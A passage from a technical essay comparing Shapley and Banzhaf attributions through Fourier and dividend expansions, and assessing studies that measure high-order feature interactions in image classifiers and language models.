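| Weighted Banzhaf (q = 0.9) | 1 | −0.80 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.41 |

Under Banzhaf, 1 − 2q is always zero, so only the single-feature coefficient remains and the attribution is −2F(i). Under Shapley, the average is ∫₀¹ (1 − 2q)^(k−1) dq, which is 1/k for odd k and 0 for even k. Butler and colleagues list both formulas. Kang and colleagues omit the factor −2 from their Shapley formula, so using it gives values of half the right size with the wrong sign.

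Swapping S for all the features outside it leaves the parity function of an even-sized set unchanged and flips the sign of the parity function of an odd-sized set. If a rule's attributions always change sign under this swap, the coefficients of even-sized sets can't contribute to them.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use this to explain paired sampling, a common technique that runs the model on each random mask and its complement. They split v into an odd part, [v(S) − v(N without S)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(N without S)]/2, and prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. Paired masks let a regression fit the two parts separately, so adding pair terms to a linear fit leaves the estimated Shapley values unchanged, as does adding fourth-order terms to a third-order fit. Their algorithm, OddSHAP, fits only terms of odd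 order. With about 100 model runs per feature, it had the best average rank of 11 methods across eight test models.

In this expansion, by contrast, the four-way AND has coefficients at every order. Each x is (1 − parity of that feature)/2, so multiplying four of them gives 16 coefficients of magnitude 20/16 = 1.25, positive for even-sized sets and negative for odd-sized ones. A feature's single-feature coefficient contributes −2 × (−1.25) = 2.5 to its attribution, which is its whole Banzhaf share of the term. Under Shapley, the three triples that contain the feature add another −2 × 3 × (−1.25)/3 = 2.5, for a total of 5. The difference between the two rules on this AND therefore comes entirely from the order-three Fourier coefficients, and the order-four coefficient affects neither rule.

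If all masks are equally likely, the variance of v is the sum of the squared coefficients other than the constant. For the AND, 27 per cent of the variance is of order one, 40 per cent of order two, 27 per cent of order three and 7 per cent of order four. Grabisch and Labreuche let each feature be present to any degree between 0 and 1, and multiply each dividend by the degrees of the features in its set. If the degrees are independent and uniformly distributed, each set of k features contributes its squared coefficient divided by 3ᵏ to the variance. Order one then accounts for 62 per cent of the AND's variance and order four for 0.6 per cent.

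The highest order is the same in all three expansions. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a theorem that dividends up to order k and Fourier terms up to order k can express the same functions. The swap doesn't change the highest order either, because multiplying out the brackets never produces a term with more features. A four-way AND therefore needs a term of order four in all three, but its coefficient is 20 as a dividend, 20 after the swap and 1.25 in the Fourier expansion. A claim about how much of the output is high-order must therefore name the expansion, which isn't necessary for a claim about the highest order present.

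The parity function is the opposite case. Let v be 1 if an odd number of the n features are present and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant of 1/2, its Fourier expansion has a single term, F(N) = −1/2. The conversion formula from the section on computing interaction terms gives every non-empty set of k features a dividend of (−2)ᵏ × (−1/2) = (−2)^(k−1). Five features therefore produce 31 nonzero dividends, ranging in magnitude from 1 to 16.

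With two or more features, the Banzhaf value of every feature is 0, because adding the feature to a set raises the output by 1 as often as it lowers it by 1. The Shapley value of every feature is 1/n if n is odd and 0 if n is even. With six features, both values are therefore 0 for every feature, even though adding any feature to a set always changes the output. These zeros are consistent with efficiency, since v(N) and v(∅) are both 0.

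For parity on five features, the dividends of orders one to five contribute 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 to each feature's Banzhaf value, which is zero because these contributions cancel. The influence score that Butler and colleagues list avoids this cancellation by adding up squares, F(T)², over all sets T containing the feature. This sum equals a quarter of the feature's average squared marginal contribution. For parity, every feature has an influence of 1/4.

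Changing the value function can have the same effect as changing the expansion. In the earlier example where random values replaced absent features, the parity of five features had a single dividend, of order five. More generally, if a model's features are independent fair coin tosses and we average over the absent ones, each dividend equals one Fourier term of the model, evaluated at the input.

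### Reading each rule as a linear fit

We can also read attributions as the slopes of a simple approximation to v, a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature present. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman showed in 1992 that the Banzhaf values are the slopes that minimise the squared error over all 2ⁿ sets, each counted equally. This follows from the Fourier expansion, whose parity functions are uncorrelated over equally weighted sets. The best fit therefore keeps only the constant and the single-feature terms. The parity of a single feature is 1 − 2x, so its slope is −2F(i).

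The Shapley values are the slopes of a different fit. Fumagalli and colleagues quote the theorem, which Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, and the squared error for any other set of size s has a weight of

1/[s(n − s) · C(n, s)].

This weight is largest for very small and very large sets. With 20 features, a set of one feature has 48,620 times the weight of a set of ten.

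Suppose the model consists only of the four-way AND. The two fits then give the following:

| Features present | Model | Banzhaf fit | Shapley fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 6.25 | 20 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf fits both turn the interaction into four separate effects. The Shapley fit is right when none or all four of the features are present, but badly wrong in between. With three features present, it predicts 15 where the model gives 0. The Banzhaf fit is closer for most sets, but gives 6.25 instead of 20 when all four features are present.

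The weights make no difference in this example, because four equal slopes that add up to 20 must each be 5. In the five-feature model, we can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of requiring the fit to match both ends. If the fit must match both ends but all other sets count equally, the slopes are 6, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5, which are the Banzhaf values plus 2 each. This constraint makes the slopes add up to the correct total, but feature 1 still ranks first. Adding the Shapley weights changes the slopes to 4, 6, 5, 5 and 5, which moves feature 1 to last.

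Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend both fits to include terms for pairs or larger sets, up to a chosen order. For the four-way AND, the equally weighted fit with pairs has a constant of 3.75, a coefficient of −5 for each feature and a coefficient of +5 for each pair. It reproduces 67 per cent of the variance, up from 27 per cent without pairs. But the model itself has no dividends of order one or two, so an analyst who stops at pairs can find strong pair interactions that come entirely from a larger term. The Banzhaf values of the fitted function are still correct, since −5 + 3 × 5/2 = 2.5.

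### What the Banzhaf discount means

Banzhaf does discount high-order interactions when they are expressed as dividends, because each member of a k-feature interaction gets 1/2^(k−1) of the dividend instead of Shapley's 1/k. After the swap, the same discount applies to redundancy, so features that can replace one another lose as much credit as features that all have to be present. In an OR over ten features, for example, each feature gets 1/512 of the OR's value under Banzhaf and 1/10 under Shapley.

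Banzhaf keeps the single-feature Fourier coefficients in full and drops all the others, including pairs. Shapley also drops the pairs, but only reduces the coefficients of higher odd order. In the linear fit, the credit from an interaction depends on how well a linear function can approximate it when every mask counts equally. The interaction's order has no direct role. The fit gives each feature 2.5 points from the four-way AND and nothing from a parity function of two or more features.

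These descriptions suggest a stricter test of whether an interaction is high-order, which is whether its largest terms stay high-order both after the swap and in the Fourier expansion. The parity of five features passes. Its largest dividend has order five, the swap changes only the constant and the signs, and its only nonconstant Fourier term also has order five. The four-way AND fails because, after the swap, its terms are all the same size and 14 of the 15 nonconstant terms have order below four.

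### Explaining a network with ANDs and ORs

Dividends need many terms to express an OR, and the swapped description needs many to express an AND. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) therefore uses both kinds of term to explain neural networks. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" could form an AND that means "calm down". In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word signals a negative opinion, so the two words form an OR.

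They split the output into two parts, v = v_AND + v_OR, and compute the ordinary dividends of the first part. For the second part, the effect of a non-empty set T is

I_OR(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v_OR(N without L), where the sum runs over all L inside T.

An AND effect is active when all its features are present, and an OR effect is active when at least one is. Adding the active effects and the constants gives the exact output for all 2ⁿ masks, however v is split between AND and OR effects. Li and Zhang choose the split that minimises the sum of the effects' absolute values, a standard way to favour having few nonzero effects. To reduce the number further, they allow an error on each mask of up to about 5 per cent of the difference between v(N) and v(∅).

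A feature's total Shapley or Banzhaf attribution is the same for every exact split. The swap doesn't change the size of either rule's attributions, so each member of a k-feature OR gets the same share as a member of a k-feature AND. For a weighted Banzhaf value, the total is also the same, but only if the OR terms use the share (1 − q)^(k−1).

The list of interactions depends on the split. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a function that adds three ANDs (over features 1, 2 and 3, features 2 and 3, and features 3 and 4) and an OR over features 4 and 5. The function has four terms if the OR is kept and six if everything is written as ANDs. Here the shorter list looks like the natural one.

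Choosing the shortest list doesn't always show whether features really interact. The model x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but its output also equals an AND plus an OR over the same two features. The OR contributes 1 when either feature is present, and the AND contributes another 1 when both are. Both lists contain two terms of size 1, so they score equally under Li and Zhang's criterion, even though the second describes the model as two interactions, an AND and an OR. Any mixture of the two lists also has the same score.

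Chen and colleagues found similar ambiguity in BERT, a trained language model. They searched twice for the sparsest split of its output on a film-review sentence, each time from a different starting point. The two results shared only 21 per cent of their 100 strongest interactions. They attribute the difference to local minima with similar scores. But the sum of absolute values is a convex function of the split, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either many splits are tied, as for x₁ + x₂, or the search stopped too early.

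Chen and colleagues respond by looking for interactions that several networks share. They choose the splits for two networks together. For each set of features, they mainly penalise the larger of the two networks' effects, so an interaction adds little to the penalty if the other network has it too. Compared with the sparsest splits, this raised the overlap between two versions of BERT and between other pairs of networks, but made the splits slightly less sparse. Some of the increase in overlap comes from the method itself, which selects splits for agreement. A shared interaction could reflect something both networks learned or just the freedom to describe both networks in similar terms.

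We also can't use sparsity to choose between AND-OR terms and Fourier terms if trained networks have few large terms in both expansions. According to *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), the number of AND and OR effects above a threshold τ grows only about as fast as n/τ, while Kang and colleagues report that networks have few large Fourier coefficients, mostly of low order. Both can be true because low-order terms stay low-order in either expansion, and there are relatively few of them. The two expansions differ most on ANDs and parities of many features.

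Il Idrissi and colleagues describe feature attribution as "a problem of representation" and point out that there is no ground truth for comparing decompositions. Testing on a model with a known formula avoids part of this difficulty, but even a known formula can have several equally short descriptions, as x₁ + x₂ shows.

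## Measuring high-order interactions in deep networks

The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ most on models with large high-order terms. A deep network can combine every input feature with every other, so such terms could dominate its output. Researchers have tried to measure whether they do, but they use "order" for two different quantities, and several of their methods would miss a large interaction among many features.

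### Adding up the dividends of each order

The signed mass of order k is the sum of the dividends of all k-feature sets:

M_k = Σ a(T), where the sum runs over all sets T of k features.

The signed masses M_k for orders k ≥ 1 add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the five-feature model they are 3 for order one, 2 for order two and 20 for order four, so order four accounts for 80 per cent of the output. Because the Shapley value divides every dividend completely among the features, the features together receive M_k from order k.

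The signed masses are the coefficients of F(q), the average output when each feature is present with probability q:

F(q) = v(∅) + M₁q + M₂q² + … + M_n qⁿ.

An analyst can learn something about high-order interactions without computing any dividends, by plotting the average output against the fraction of features present. If each feature only has an effect of its own, the plot is a straight line. If the output stays flat until nearly all features are present and then jumps, the model must have high-order terms. Estimating the separate coefficients is much harder, because small errors in the averages become huge errors at the middle orders.

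Positive and negative dividends of the same order can cancel in the signed mass. The absolute mass, which is the sum of |a(T)| over the same sets, avoids this but can be large even for a simple function. For an OR over ten features, the absolute masses of all orders add up to 1,023. The largest part, 252, is of order five, although any one feature is enough to produce the full output of 1. The signs alternate because each larger set corrects the overcounting by the smaller sets inside it. The majority vote of nine features has an absolute mass of 1,471, also for an output of 1. A large absolute mass at the middle orders may therefore only mean that dividends are an inefficient way to represent the model.

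Noise also adds to the absolute mass. In the earlier example with 20 features and an error of 0.01 in each output, the estimated dividends of order ten would have an absolute mass of about 47,000 even if every true dividend were zero, partly because there are so many sets of that size. Dividing the absolute mass by the number of sets gives the average strength of a term. An order can easily have the weakest terms on average and the largest total.

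For a feature i, the contribution of order k to its Shapley value is the sum of a(T)/k over the k-feature sets T that contain i. Feature 2 of the five-feature model gets 1 from its pair and 5 from the four-way term, so 83 per cent of its Shapley value comes from order four. Percentages like this make sense only if the contributions have the same sign. In the majority vote, the terms of order five alone give each feature 126 times its Shapley value, and the other orders cancel nearly all of it. When the signs differ, it is better to report the signed amount for each order next to the total.

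### Order as the number of other features present

The most widely discussed claim that networks have strong high-order interactions uses "order" in another sense. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, look only at interactions between two features, i and j. They average the size of that interaction over all sets S of exactly m other features:

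I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average of [v(S ∪ ij) − v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) + v(S)].

The expression in brackets is the amount by which the presence of j changes the marginal contribution of i. Deng and colleagues call m the order, so their interaction of order 50 is between two features while 50 others are present.

To connect this with dividends, note that the bracket equals the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain i and j and whose other members are in S. If T has k features, its k − 2 other members all lie in a random set of m features with probability C(m, k−2)/C(n−2, k−2). Therefore

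I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = Σ [C(m, k−2)/C(n−2, k−2)] · a(T), where the sum runs over all T that contain i and j.

The dividend of the pair itself has a weight of 1 whatever m is, so a model with no terms above order two has the same interaction strength at every m. A triple has a weight of m/(n−2), which grows steadily as more features are present, and a k-feature term has no effect until m reaches k − 2. The weights of each k-feature term add up to (n−1)/(k−1) over all m, which is the relation to dividends that Deng and colleagues prove.

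A strong interaction at a high m therefore does not prove that a model has high-order dividends. Suppose a model has 12 features, every pair has a dividend of 1, every triple has a dividend of −0.2, and every larger set has a dividend of 0. With m other features present, the interaction of each pair is 1 − 0.2m, which is 1 when no others are present, 0 when five are, and −1 when all ten are. The interaction is as strong in absolute value with all ten present as with none, although the model has no dividends above order three.

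### The representation bottleneck

Deng and colleagues found a curve of this shape in trained networks. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, all image classifiers from the 2010s, on three photo datasets. They split each image into 16 × 16 patches and replaced absent patches with the average pixel value. The output was the log-odds of the correct class. For each of 50 images, they sampled 200 pairs of nearby patches, and for each pair and each m, they sampled 100 sets of other patches. They averaged the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over pairs and images.

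The interactions were usually strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the other patches were present, and weak when about half were. Networks of five and eight layers trained on two tabular datasets, with 12 and 10 features, showed the same pattern. A ResNet trained on small colour photographs showed it throughout training. Deng and colleagues call this a representation bottleneck, meaning that very simple and very complex interactions are easy for networks to learn but those in between are hard.

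Their explanation is that learning signals cancel. There are few sets with very small or very large m but an enormous number with a middling m, and if the signals from different sets are independent with a mean of zero, their average over many sets is close to zero. Under these assumptions, the strength of learning is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / [n(n − 1) · √C(n−2, m)].

For 100 features, the formula makes interactions at m = 49 about 300 trillion times weaker than those at m = 0, which is far too extreme to match the measured curves. Deng and colleagues get a good match by using a smaller number of features in the formula, arguing that a network's internal representation is redundant. Because that number is a free parameter, the match is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

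Cancellation could also affect the measurement itself, which averages each pair's interaction over the sets S before taking the absolute value. If two patches reinforce each other in some surroundings and weaken each other in others, the average is small even if the interaction is strong every time. The dip in the middle may therefore reflect interactions that vary with their surroundings, as one would expect of a network that combines many patches.

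Strong interactions at the highest values of m also contribute little to the output. Deng and colleagues show that v(N) is the sum of v(∅), the effects of single features, and a weighted sum of all the I⁽ᵐ⁾, with weights proportional to n − 1 − m. For 100 features, the ten highest values of m have about 1 per cent of the total weight, compared with 19 per cent for the ten lowest. The curves of interaction strength do not include these weights.

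Their most useful experiment may be the one in which they deliberately changed the curve. They added terms to the training objective to produce versions of AlexNet that relied mainly on interactions at low, middle or high values of m. On the small photographs, the normal network classified 88.5 per cent correctly and the three altered ones 87.0, 86.7 and 88.7 per cent. Networks can evidently perform the same task about equally well with different mixes of interactions, so a finding about one network's interactions need not hold for another that is just as accurate. The mix did affect robustness. For an eight-layer network trained on census data, strengthening the interactions at high m and suppressing those at low m cut its accuracy on inputs altered to mislead it from 39.3 to 2.0 per cent.

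### Sparse dividends

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which wrote the bottleneck paper, has also measured dividends directly. For the two tabular datasets, Deng and colleagues used a five-layer network and computed the dividends of all subsets of an input's features, 4,096 for 12 features and 1,024 for 10. Most were close to zero and a few were large. Ren and colleagues report that fewer than 100 sizeable terms are usually enough to approximate a network's output on every masked version of an input. They also found that white-noise images produced far fewer sizeable terms than ordinary images, so the terms seem to reflect something the network has learned about its inputs.

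A small set of terms can still include high-order ones. With 12 features, there are 78 sets of one or two features, so a hundred terms could consist mostly of these, but they could also include the dividend of all 12.

Qihan Ren and colleagues (2024) proved that the dividends must be sparse if the network has no interactions above a certain order, its average confidence rises as fewer features are masked, and its confidence does not fall too quickly as more are masked. The first condition excludes very high orders by assumption. A large AND violates the third because its output drops to zero as soon as one feature is missing. The theorem explains why a network that handles partly masked inputs well has few sizeable terms, but it does not establish whether a particular network handles them well.

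*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), also from Zhang's group, describes how the dividends change during training. A network with random initial weights has many medium- and high-order interactions. Training first removes most of these, then adds interactions of gradually increasing order. The paper links the second phase to overfitting and reports that high-order interactions generalize less well to new data. If so, the share of a network's output that comes from high-order interactions depends partly on when training stopped.

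This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that strong interactions at high m are present throughout training. The 12-feature example shows that strong interactions at high m can occur without any dividends above order three.

### Language and vision-language models

Since 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX have extended the measurements to inputs with hundreds of features, using Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to DistilBERT, a small version of the language model BERT, as it classified 160 film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words. They also applied it to a Llama model with three billion parameters as it answered two sets of reading questions. They replaced absent words or sentences with the marker for an unknown word. Most of the coefficients they found involved fewer than five features.

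That result depends partly on the search. Kang and colleagues limited it to sets of about five features because larger sets seemed rare, but this limit also makes larger sets hard to find. The individual interactions they report are of low order and easy to interpret. For example, in a question with 128 sentences of background, the strongest interaction of order three was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

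In another example, the trolley is rolling away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found an interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the familiar version of the puzzle too well.

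Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX on DistilBERT with film reviews of 256 to 512 words, and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with 60 to 85 image patches and words. For both models, about 200 Fourier coefficients reproduced the output as well as a much longer list, so the reviews needed fewer terms than they had words. The coefficients were also hierarchical, meaning that when Butler and colleagues removed one feature from the set belonging to a large coefficient, the coefficient of the remaining set was usually among the large ones too (on average, more than 80 per cent of the time).

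A single AND also produces this pattern, because its one dividend corresponds to equally large Fourier coefficients for all subsets of its features. So we can't conclude from the pattern that high-order dividends rarely occur without low-order ones.

Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with fits that give each feature one fixed effect. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better, so interactions matter. In a separate experiment, the features were the 96 attention heads (components that pass information between words) in three neighbouring layers of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The output was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions when some of the heads were switched off. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger part of the variation in the last three layers than in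 the first three.

These studies suggest that a small number of low-order terms account for most of the variation in language models' outputs under random masking. They provide very little evidence about large ANDs, because masks that hide half the features almost never leave every member of a large AND visible. Masks that hid only a tenth of the features would provide more, since all the members of a 20-way AND would be visible in 12 per cent of them.

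Both groups also tested inputs closer to the full one. They masked only the few features with the most influence in the fitted model and measured how far the network's output moved. The features that ProxySPEX selected moved the output further than those selected by the fits without interactions. But masking a feature that belongs to a large AND also moves the output, even if the fit has not identified the other members. To test whether low-order terms explain the unmasked prediction, one would have to compare the size of the change with the size that the fit predicts.

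### How units, masks and fitting affect the result

The measured order also depends on what counts as a feature. If an analyst merges features into larger units, a term's order becomes the number of units it involves. For example, an interaction between 20 image patches and 10 words has order 30, but it has order 2 if the whole image is one unit and the whole text is another.

In *INTER*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use these two units to study why vision-language models describe things that are not in the picture. For four models, they computed the dividend of image and prompt together in the logit of each generated word. Its average absolute value on two test collections ranged from 0.06 to 2.10. They take these above-zero averages as evidence that the models use interactions, but any model that is not exactly additive would have an average above zero. They also found that answers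 to yes-or-no questions were more often correct when the interaction was stronger, which is more informative. Neither result bears on high orders, since two units cannot produce a term of order above two.

Smaller differences in units also matter. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, discuss the sentence "It was raining cats and dogs outside", in which a network may treat the idiom as a single AND. The AND has order five if a program splits "raining" into "rain" and "-ing", and order four if it keeps the word whole. As with "New" and "York" earlier, merging the pieces lowers their combined Shapley share, here from 2/5 of the term to 1/4.

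Zheng and colleagues trace such conflicts to interactions that contain only some members of a group. This explanation holds for the new attribution they define, which gives "raining" 2/5, but not for the ordinary Shapley value, which produces a conflict in the example even though the only interaction contains both pieces. They also note that researchers often choose meaningful groups by hand, such as the pixels that make up a cat's eyes. Grouping the pixels into eyes, ears and nose removes most of the high-order interactions before the measurement begins.

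The masking method can also change the measured order of an interaction. Ren and colleagues proved that incorrect baseline values can split one high-order product into many lower-order terms. They prefer the baseline that leaves the fewest and weakest terms, so any sparsity found with that baseline is partly a result of choosing it to produce sparsity.

The same concern applies to the AND-OR explanations that Zhang's group uses, because the analyst chooses the split between ANDs and ORs to make the explanation sparse. Each set of features has two terms but only one output to match, so even random outputs would have an optimal split in which at least half of the terms are exactly zero. To show that the sparsity comes from the network, one would have to apply the same procedure to randomly shuffled outputs and find many more large terms than with the original outputs.

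| Study | Models | Input units | What replaces absent units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Image classifiers | 16 × 16 patches | Average pixel value | Pairs interact strongly when few or nearly all other patches are present |
| Deng and colleagues | Five-layer networks for tables | 10 or 12 features | A fixed baseline value | Most dividends are close to zero |
| Kang and colleagues | DistilBERT, Llama | Words or sentences, up to about 2,000 | Marker for an unknown word | Most Fourier coefficients found involve fewer than five features |
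| Butler and colleagues | DistilBERT, CLIP | 256–512 words, or 60–85 patches and words | Placeholder words or blank patches | About 200 Fourier coefficients are enough |
| Dong and colleagues | Four vision-language models | Image and prompt | One or both are absent | The pair's dividend averages 0.06 to 2.10 |

These results don't establish that high-order interactions dominate deep networks. The large terms found so far in language models are mostly of low order, and the strong "high-order" interactions in image classifiers are high-order only in Deng and colleagues' sense. But the experiments don't rule out large high-order terms, because random masks that hide half the input can hardly detect them. The language models tested are also small by the standards of 2026.

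### Attributions from a half-masked model

If a network has an interaction of order 20, whether it is visible in the attributions depends on the rule. Shapley gives each of the 20 features 5 per cent of the term, while Banzhaf gives each about 0.0002 per cent. If the term is worth 20 points, each feature gets one point under Shapley and about 0.00004 points under Banzhaf.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values evaluate the network on very different inputs. With 100 features, a feature can join sets of 0 to 99 others. Under Banzhaf, these sets contain about 50 features on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and sets of 35 to 64 have 99.7 per cent of the weight. The Banzhaf value therefore mostly describes how the network behaves when about half of its input is missing. Shapley gives each set size from 0 to 99 a weight of 1 per cent, so sets of at least 90 have 10 per cent of the weight.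 Under Banzhaf, the same sets have a fraction of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

How much this reveals about the unmasked prediction depends on how a feature's effect changes as more of the input becomes visible. The weighted Banzhaf value Bᵢ(q) measures exactly this. For the five-feature model, it gives the following:

| Probability q that each other feature is present | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
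|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of feature 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Effect of feature 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 22 |
| Effect of feature 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 20 |
| Average output F(q) | 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 25 |

The column for q = 0.5 gives the Banzhaf values of the three features, and the last column gives the loss in output when only that feature is removed from the full input. For feature 1, the two numbers are close, so its Banzhaf value is a fair guide to its role in the prediction. Feature 3 has a Banzhaf value of only 2.5, but removing it lowers the output by 20 points. Its value exceeds that of feature 1 once about 59 per cent of the other features are present.

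The last row gives a quick way to check, without computing attributions, whether Banzhaf values can help explain the full output. With half its features present, the model produces on average only 3.3 of its 25 points, so the Banzhaf values describe the model when it has mostly failed to respond to the input. Similarly, if an image classifier showed no sign of recognising a dog when half of the picture was grey, its Banzhaf values would do little to explain why it recognised the dog in the full picture. If its average output with half the picture visible were already close to its output for the full picture, the Banzhaf values would at least describe a network that recognises the dog, though they could still miss features that matter only in the full input.

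Half-masked inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. Replacing half the patches of a photograph with grey creates edges and textures that ordinary photographs don't have, and a text with every second word masked is unlike ordinary text. The network's response to such inputs may depend more on the masks than on the features. The Shapley value has this problem too, since 30 per cent of its weight lies on the same range of 35 to 64 features and another 35 per cent on inputs with even fewer.

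In some applications, half-masked sets are ordinary. Butler and colleagues also studied how 50,000 training images affect an image classifier's predictions. They used 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of the images. The players here are the training images, and half of a large training set is still a normal training set. A Banzhaf value therefore describes an image's effect on a classifier that someone might train, although the effect may be smaller in one trained on all 50,000 images.

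Because the Shapley value is efficient, it accounts for the whole output even when most of it appears only near the full input. In a 20-way AND, each feature gets 5 per cent of the output, and about 88 per cent of that share comes from values of q above 0.9, where nearly everything is visible. But we cannot tell from a Shapley value alone which values of q contributed to it. Each feature in a 20-way OR also gets 5 per cent, although about 88 per cent of that share comes from values of q below 0.1 and removing one of these features from the full input changes nothing.

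The Shapley and Banzhaf values can agree with each other and still differ from the effect of removing a feature. If a feature's only term is a pair with a dividend of 10, its effect rises in a straight line from 0 to 10 as q goes from 0 to 1. Both values are then 5, but removing the feature when all the others are present changes the output by 10. The three numbers are about the same only when the feature's effect stays roughly constant as q rises. Estimating the effect at q = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1 tests this more directly than trying to recover every interaction.

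## Choosing a rule, or reporting the interactions undivided

In the five-feature model, 20 of the 25 points come from one term that features 2, 3, 4 and 5 share. An analyst who needs one number per feature can divide the 20 points equally, assign only some of them or divide them unequally. Otherwise, the analyst can report the term undivided, next to the smaller terms.

### Equal shares

In the unanimity game of a set T, the k members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. For the Shapley value, efficiency then fixes each share at 1/k.

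But the members are interchangeable only within that one term. In the whole model, feature 1 adds 3 by itself and feature 2 adds nothing, yet the Shapley value splits their joint 2 points evenly, because linearity requires a rule to divide each term as if it were the entire model. A rule that used the features' separate effects could be symmetric and efficient and still assign both points to feature 1. Linearity is convenient because it lets a program add up attributions over the trees of an ensemble, but it isn't evidence that two features contributed equally.

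Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that Shapley's axioms do little to justify using his value to explain a model. They think SHAP is appealing mainly because its numbers add up to the prediction. They also note that the Shapley value uses the maximum-entropy distribution over the orders in which features can enter, which is the distribution that assumes least about the order. That makes equal shares a sensible default when nothing is known to distinguish the features.

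Others doubt that the total should be kept at all. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that efficiency undervalues features whose interactions are negative. One of their examples is the function

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where each x is again 1 for present and 0 for absent. Feature 8 alone produces 7 and feature 4 alone produces 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Features 5, 6 and 7 can nearly replace feature 8, which lowers its value. Chang and colleagues write the Shapley value as a feature's own effect plus a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions, each measured with various other features present. Their alternative drops the negative interactions from this sum, and it gives features 8 and 4 the values 7 and 4.

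Feature 8's value is low because the Shapley and Banzhaf values both average over sets that already contain a near-substitute for it. Efficiency is not the cause, since the Banzhaf value isn't efficient and the gap is wider under it, with only 1.75 for feature 8 and 3.125 for feature 4. Whether the result is wrong depends on the question, because removing feature 8 from the full input lowers the output by 1 point and removing feature 4 lowers it by 3. The alternative gives each of the eight features what it produces alone, and these amounts add up to 32 for an output of 11. Chang and colleagues themselves advise care in regression problems, where a fall in the output can be meaningful.

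### Discounted shares and noise

The Banzhaf value describes what a feature does when about half of the others are present. Using it is easiest to defend if the model actually receives incomplete inputs. If a tenth of the fields on a bank's loan forms are blank, independently of one another, the weighted Banzhaf value with q = 0.9 is the average change in the output from filling in a given field. The data on missing fields should determine q. If applicants tend to skip whole pages, no semivalue fits, because a semivalue's weights depend only on how many fields are present. The analyst should then average over the patterns that actually occur.

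Discounting also reduces noise. Suppose each v(S) has an independent error with variance s². In the attribution of feature i, each of the 2ⁿ values appears exactly once, with a weight of plus or minus w_s, where s in the subscript is the number of other features present. The variance of the attribution is therefore

2s² · Σ C(n−1, j) · w_j², where j runs from 0 to n − 1.

The variance is s²/2^(n−2) for the Banzhaf value and (2s²/n²) · Σ 1/C(n−1, j) for the Shapley value. With ten features, these are 0.0039s² and 0.046s², so the standard deviations are 0.063s and 0.215s.

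The Banzhaf value has the least noise of any semivalue because it weights a feature's 2^(n−1) marginal contributions equally. The weights must sum to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal.

Part of the extra noise in the Shapley value comes from efficiency, the requirement that the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). This total has a variance of 2s². If ten numbers have a sum with that variance, their own variances must average at least 2s²/100, or 0.02s². Every efficient rule for ten features therefore has at least five times the Banzhaf value's variance, on average over the features.

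Repeating the model runs on a small number of sets greatly reduces the Shapley value's variance. About 86 per cent of that variance comes from four values, v(∅), v(i), v(N without i) and v(N), each of which has a weight of 1/10. Across all ten features, these values involve 22 sets. Running the model ten times on each of them instead of once, and averaging the results, adds 198 runs to the original 1,024 and cuts the variance from 0.046s² to 0.010s².

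The Banzhaf value also shrinks the shares the analyst is trying to detect. The table shows each member's share of a term worth 10s, measured in standard deviations of noise, with ten features and one run per set.

| Order of the term | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley | 15 | 12 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

A member's share of an interaction term is easier to distinguish from noise under Banzhaf up to order five, and under Shapley from order six on. Low noise therefore favors discounting only when the terms of interest are of fairly low order.

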